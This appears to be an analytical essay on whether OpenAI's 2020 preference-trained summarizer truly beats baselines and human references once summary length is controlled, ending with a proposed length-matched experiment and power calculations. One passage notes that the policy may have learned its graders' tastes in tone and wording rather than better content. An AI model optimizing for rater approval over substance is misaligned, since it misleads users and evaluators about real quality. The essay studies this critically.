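There are no results for the 2020 models at several set lengths, so this rule can't be applied to them. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's chart of quality at different lengths, in which the 6.7B policy scores higher than its baseline at every length shown. But the policy determined the length of each summary, and it might do worse if it had to stop at 28 tokens on every post.

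The shared-task controls seem unlikely to reverse the conclusions completely. Shapira and colleagues found large changes in rank between 50 and 400 words, an eightfold range, but the 14 systems they compared often had similar scores. References in the TL;DR dataset vary only twofold in length, and *DUC in context* reports little change in relative performance even over the wider range.

But the size of the lead could well change. On news articles, the policy's ratings rose more than twice as fast with length as the baseline's. If that is because the policy is really better at using space, their ratings should be close at 24 tokens, where a summary has little room for more than the main problem and the question, and further apart at 48.

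### A reader's task

Nobody has tested whether people can do more after reading the policy's summaries than after reading the baseline's. OpenAI came close, because its labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. Comparing those notes with the posts would show how often a summary misled the labelers or left them guessing.

The policy would probably win at its usual length, since labelers rated its summaries higher on both coverage and accuracy. Its 8.4 extra words take about two seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. A 200-word post takes 50 seconds, so the longer summary saves time overall if it spares readers from opening the post once in every 24 cases. The SUMMAC approach, which counts readers' time, therefore penalizes length only slightly when summaries are this short.

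Lengths still need to be matched when summaries are judged by a reader's task. Clarke and Lapata tested their sentence-compression system in 2007 by having people answer questions about a document from its shortened version. Their system did significantly better than McDonald's, but it kept 65.4% of the text and McDonald's kept 60.1%. Napoles and colleagues considered the result inconclusive because readers can answer more questions from a longer version. They put the difference at about 80 words per document. Their own figures (20 sentences of about 24 words each) imply only about 25, though even that many could contain several answers.

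If the task used summaries of equal length, the verdict would be much less certain. The policy's better accuracy should still help, but part of its lead in coverage would disappear.

### Equal compression, or shorter and as good

Napoles and colleagues would reject the raw 2020 comparison. They called a 2009 claim that one compression system beat another "unverifiable without further comparison" because the first system kept 45% to 74% of the source and the second kept 35%. OpenAI's policy wrote 34% more than its baseline, so by the same standard the raw gap between them doesn't show that the policy is better.

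The length-matched results fare better. Both systems summarize the same posts, so equal length means equal compression, and a win at equal length meets the rule's first condition. The chart of quality by length is better evidence of this than the adjusted win rate of 65%. Each point in the chart describes summaries the systems wrote at that length, while the 65% is a regression's prediction, so a strict reader of the rule might accept only the chart.

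The rule's second condition, that a system can win with shorter output that is at least as good, settles some cases without any adjustment:

- In the post about video games, the baseline's 18 words got the same ratings as the policy's 27, so the baseline wins.
- Roit and colleagues' summarizer, trained to be consistent with its source, wrote less than its baseline on XSum and got better ratings. It passes easily, although it didn't learn from preferences.
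- The human writers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* win, since their summaries were both shorter than the models' and better liked.

On news articles, the rule does not determine whether OpenAI's policy or the references are better. The policy's summaries were shorter and rated lower, so neither side meets either condition. The same is true of the supervised model trained on news. This result is sensible because the estimates at equal length depended heavily on which summaries the adjustment lengthened or shortened.

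### Normalization by a random summarizer

Sun and colleagues' method would probably reverse the ranking on TL;DR if the scores came from ROUGE. When each model wrote its most probable summary, OpenAI's policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised baselines. Random sentences as long as the policies' summaries would probably score higher than random sentences as long as the baselines' summaries, so dividing by those scores would put the policies further behind.

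This is a reason to distrust ROUGE here rather than the policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised baselines' summaries, but on only about 50% of those between the policy's, which is no better than chance. Normalizing ROUGE doesn't help, because the score doesn't separate good summaries from bad ones.

Sun and colleagues expected that human ratings would also become more meaningful with normalization. That would require people to rate random sentences from Reddit posts at several lengths, and OpenAI collected no such ratings. The nearest thing is its ratings for the first two sentences of each post:

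| Post | First two sentences | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A missed week of shifts | 51 words, rated 3 of 7 | 27 words, rated 3 |
| An uncertain new relationship | 32 words, rated 1 | 17 words, rated 2 |
| A boyfriend who plays video games all day | 17 words, rated 2 | 18 words, rated 7 |

(The 51 words are really three sentences, which OpenAI's program seems to have counted as two.)

Summaries twice as long got no higher ratings when their content was poorly chosen. Stiennon and colleagues also report that simple copying generally did poorly on TL;DR, although in 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences to a trained model's output almost every time. The closer supervision of labelers in 2020 seems to have made a difference. If random text gets low ratings at both 25 and 33 words, dividing by those ratings would barely change the comparison, and the policy would keep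 its lead.

### Three conclusions that fare differently

OpenAI's paper supports three conclusions that readers tend to treat as one. The table gives win rates against the human references. The equal-length figures for the two supervised models assume that both gain the four points estimated earlier for the 6.7B baseline. The raw win rate for that baseline is also an assumption.

| Conclusion | Published | At equal length |
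|---|---|---|
| Preference training beats supervised training (6.7B models) | 70% and about 43% | 65% and about 47% |
| The policy's summaries beat human references | 70% | 65% |
| A 1.3B policy beats a supervised model ten times its size | 61% and 43% | about 56% and 47% |

The first conclusion is the least likely to change. It holds under a hard length limit, in the comparison at equal compression, and probably with normalized human ratings. It fails only if brevity makes up a large share of the score. Later studies by other teams, with different models and raters, also found that the preference-trained summarizer did better at equal length.

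The policy's summaries beat these particular human references, which Reddit users wrote as they finished their posts, with no reason to write for a stranger. Labelers gave the human summary of the post about the new relationship only 4 out of 7 for accuracy. On news articles, the references win under a hard length limit and lose under the 2002 brevity formula. Even much stronger models lose to careful writers on longer sources, as in the 2026 study. "Better than human summaries" is therefore too broad a description of the 2020 result, whatever the length rule.

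The comparison between the small policy and the large supervised model is the most fragile. The small policy leads by 18 points, but by only about 9 at equal length. If results against the references are a fair guide, the small policy would have beaten the large model in a direct comparison about 67% of the time, and about 59% at equal length.

The news results raise a similar doubt about whether the 1.3B policy beats a baseline five times its size. The policy's summaries scored 4.86 on average and the 6.7B baseline's scored 4.41, but the policy's were also longer, averaging 166 characters to the baseline's 127. Based on how its scores rise with length, the baseline would score about 4.56 at the policy's length, still 0.3 points behind. The policy's scores rise more steeply, so at the baseline's length it would score about 4.36, slightly below the baseline. Both estimates move a system about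 1.3 standard deviations from its average length, so there is little reason to prefer either.

OpenAI also trained the supervised models at a lower numerical precision than the policies, which put them at a slight disadvantage. It estimated that correcting this would help less than making the models 20% larger. That is too little to change the first conclusion, but it is another small reason for caution about the third.

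### Does length control go too far, or not far enough?

The best argument against length control is that it takes away credit for coverage that readers need. The post about the new relationship is a good example. The 17-word summary repeats the title, while the 42-word one says what happened and what the writer wants to know. OpenAI's five-point drop, combined with Zhao and colleagues' averages of 33.0 words for the policy and 27.1 for references, implies a length effect of roughly 1.2 in the regression. With that effect, the regression would predict that labelers choose the 42-word summary over the 17-word one 74% of the time even if the two systems were equally good. Attributing most of that preference to length is technically correct, but it misses what was wrong with the baseline, which often stopped before it had said anything useful.

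OpenAI's editing experiment supports the same conclusion, since about three-quarters of the improvements made a summary longer. If the limit is 48 tokens and the reader would want the missing facts, writing only 25 words is a fault, and training that corrects it improves the model.

A skeptic can reply that comparing summaries of equal length controls for very little. Preference training teaches a model whatever raters like, which may include a friendly tone, familiar wording or dense sentences. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may overfit to evaluations in which raters simply say what they prefer, because raters have general tastes that have little to do with the source. This worry is stronger for OpenAI's study, because labelers from the same project supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries. The policy had therefore learned its graders'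 tastes, and adjusting for length would not remove that advantage.

Copying is the easiest of these to dismiss, since the 6.7B policy copied slightly less than its baseline. Density remains an open question because OpenAI didn't count facts per word. Tone is hard to classify because labelers were instructed to consider whether a summary was "written in the same style as the original post". A labeler who liked "I royally screwed up" was following those instructions, even though the phrase adds no fact.

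The first argument shows that 65% is no more accurate than 70% as a measure of the policy, since a reader with room for 48 tokens gets the longer summary. The second shows that we can't treat 65% as the share of wins due to better content. Running more regressions on the old data won't separate content from tone, because the labelers gave a single verdict on both.

### A decisive test

A better experiment would have both systems write at the same set lengths and measure what readers learn as well as what they like. OpenAI released only its 1.3B models, so outsiders can't rerun the 6.7B policy. The natural starting point is the work of Huang and colleagues, who have published their code and trained models at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The two larger models outperform OpenAI's 1.3B model.

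The target lengths could be 24, 36 and 48 tokens, which cover the range of the references. Both systems need retraining with the target length in the prompt. The supervised baseline can learn from references labelled with their own lengths. The policy's reward model should compare only summaries of similar length, and a summary that misses its target by more than two tokens should get a fixed low reward. Researchers should report how often each system misses, since excluding those summaries could mean that one system is evaluated only on the posts it finds easy.

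The models must also learn when to stop. Huang and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of using the marker that ends a summary as filler to make training examples equally long. Training then ignores the marker, so the model tends to keep writing, and its summaries are longer for reasons unrelated to preferences.

Raters should have had no part in the training and should see the two summaries in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. About two-thirds of TL;DR posts concern relationships, so half of the test posts should come from other topics. Every rater should see the same layout, because Napoles and colleagues found that people rated the grammar of a shortened sentence about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale when the original was beside it.

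For the question-answering task, other people would read only the post and write five questions that someone giving advice would need answered. For the roommate post, these might include who is on the lease and whether the writer can afford to keep paying. Each reader would then see one summary and answer the questions, with "not in the summary" as an option. The questions would be the same for all three lengths, much as Shapira and colleagues used one set of short references for summaries of every length.

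The combination of results would show where the lead comes from:

| Raters' preference at equal length | Questions answered | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy ahead | Policy ahead | The policy conveys more of what matters |
| Policy ahead | No difference | Raters like its tone or wording |
| Policy ahead only at 48 tokens | Policy ahead only at 48 tokens | The policy makes better use of extra space |
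| No difference | No difference | The published lead came mainly from length |

The test has to be large, because the differences in dispute are small. Suppose the policy's true win rate is 60% at one length and 65% at another. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of judgements at each length is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

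The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three lengths would take about 4,400 judgements, 7% of the number OpenAI collected for training. Comparing every pair of lengths requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 1,960 per length.

These figures assume one judgement per post. OpenAI found that a majority vote of three labelers agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. But three judgements of the same pair of summaries are not fully independent. With the 73% agreement between labelers in OpenAI's final evaluation, the test would need about 2,700 judgements at each length, three for each of about 900 posts. OpenAI held out roughly 6,200 posts and used 1,913 of them to choose between models, so enough remain.

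Liu and colleagues found that most studies of summaries use 50 to 100 documents, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when two systems are more than five points apart on ROUGE-1 recall. For systems one or two points apart, the chance was about 20% with 100 documents and about 50% with 500. A small study that finds no difference at equal length would therefore be weak evidence that length explains the entire quality gain.

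A smaller test could show whether preference training helps at all at a given length. If the policy's true win rate is 60%, about 190 judgements give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 50%.
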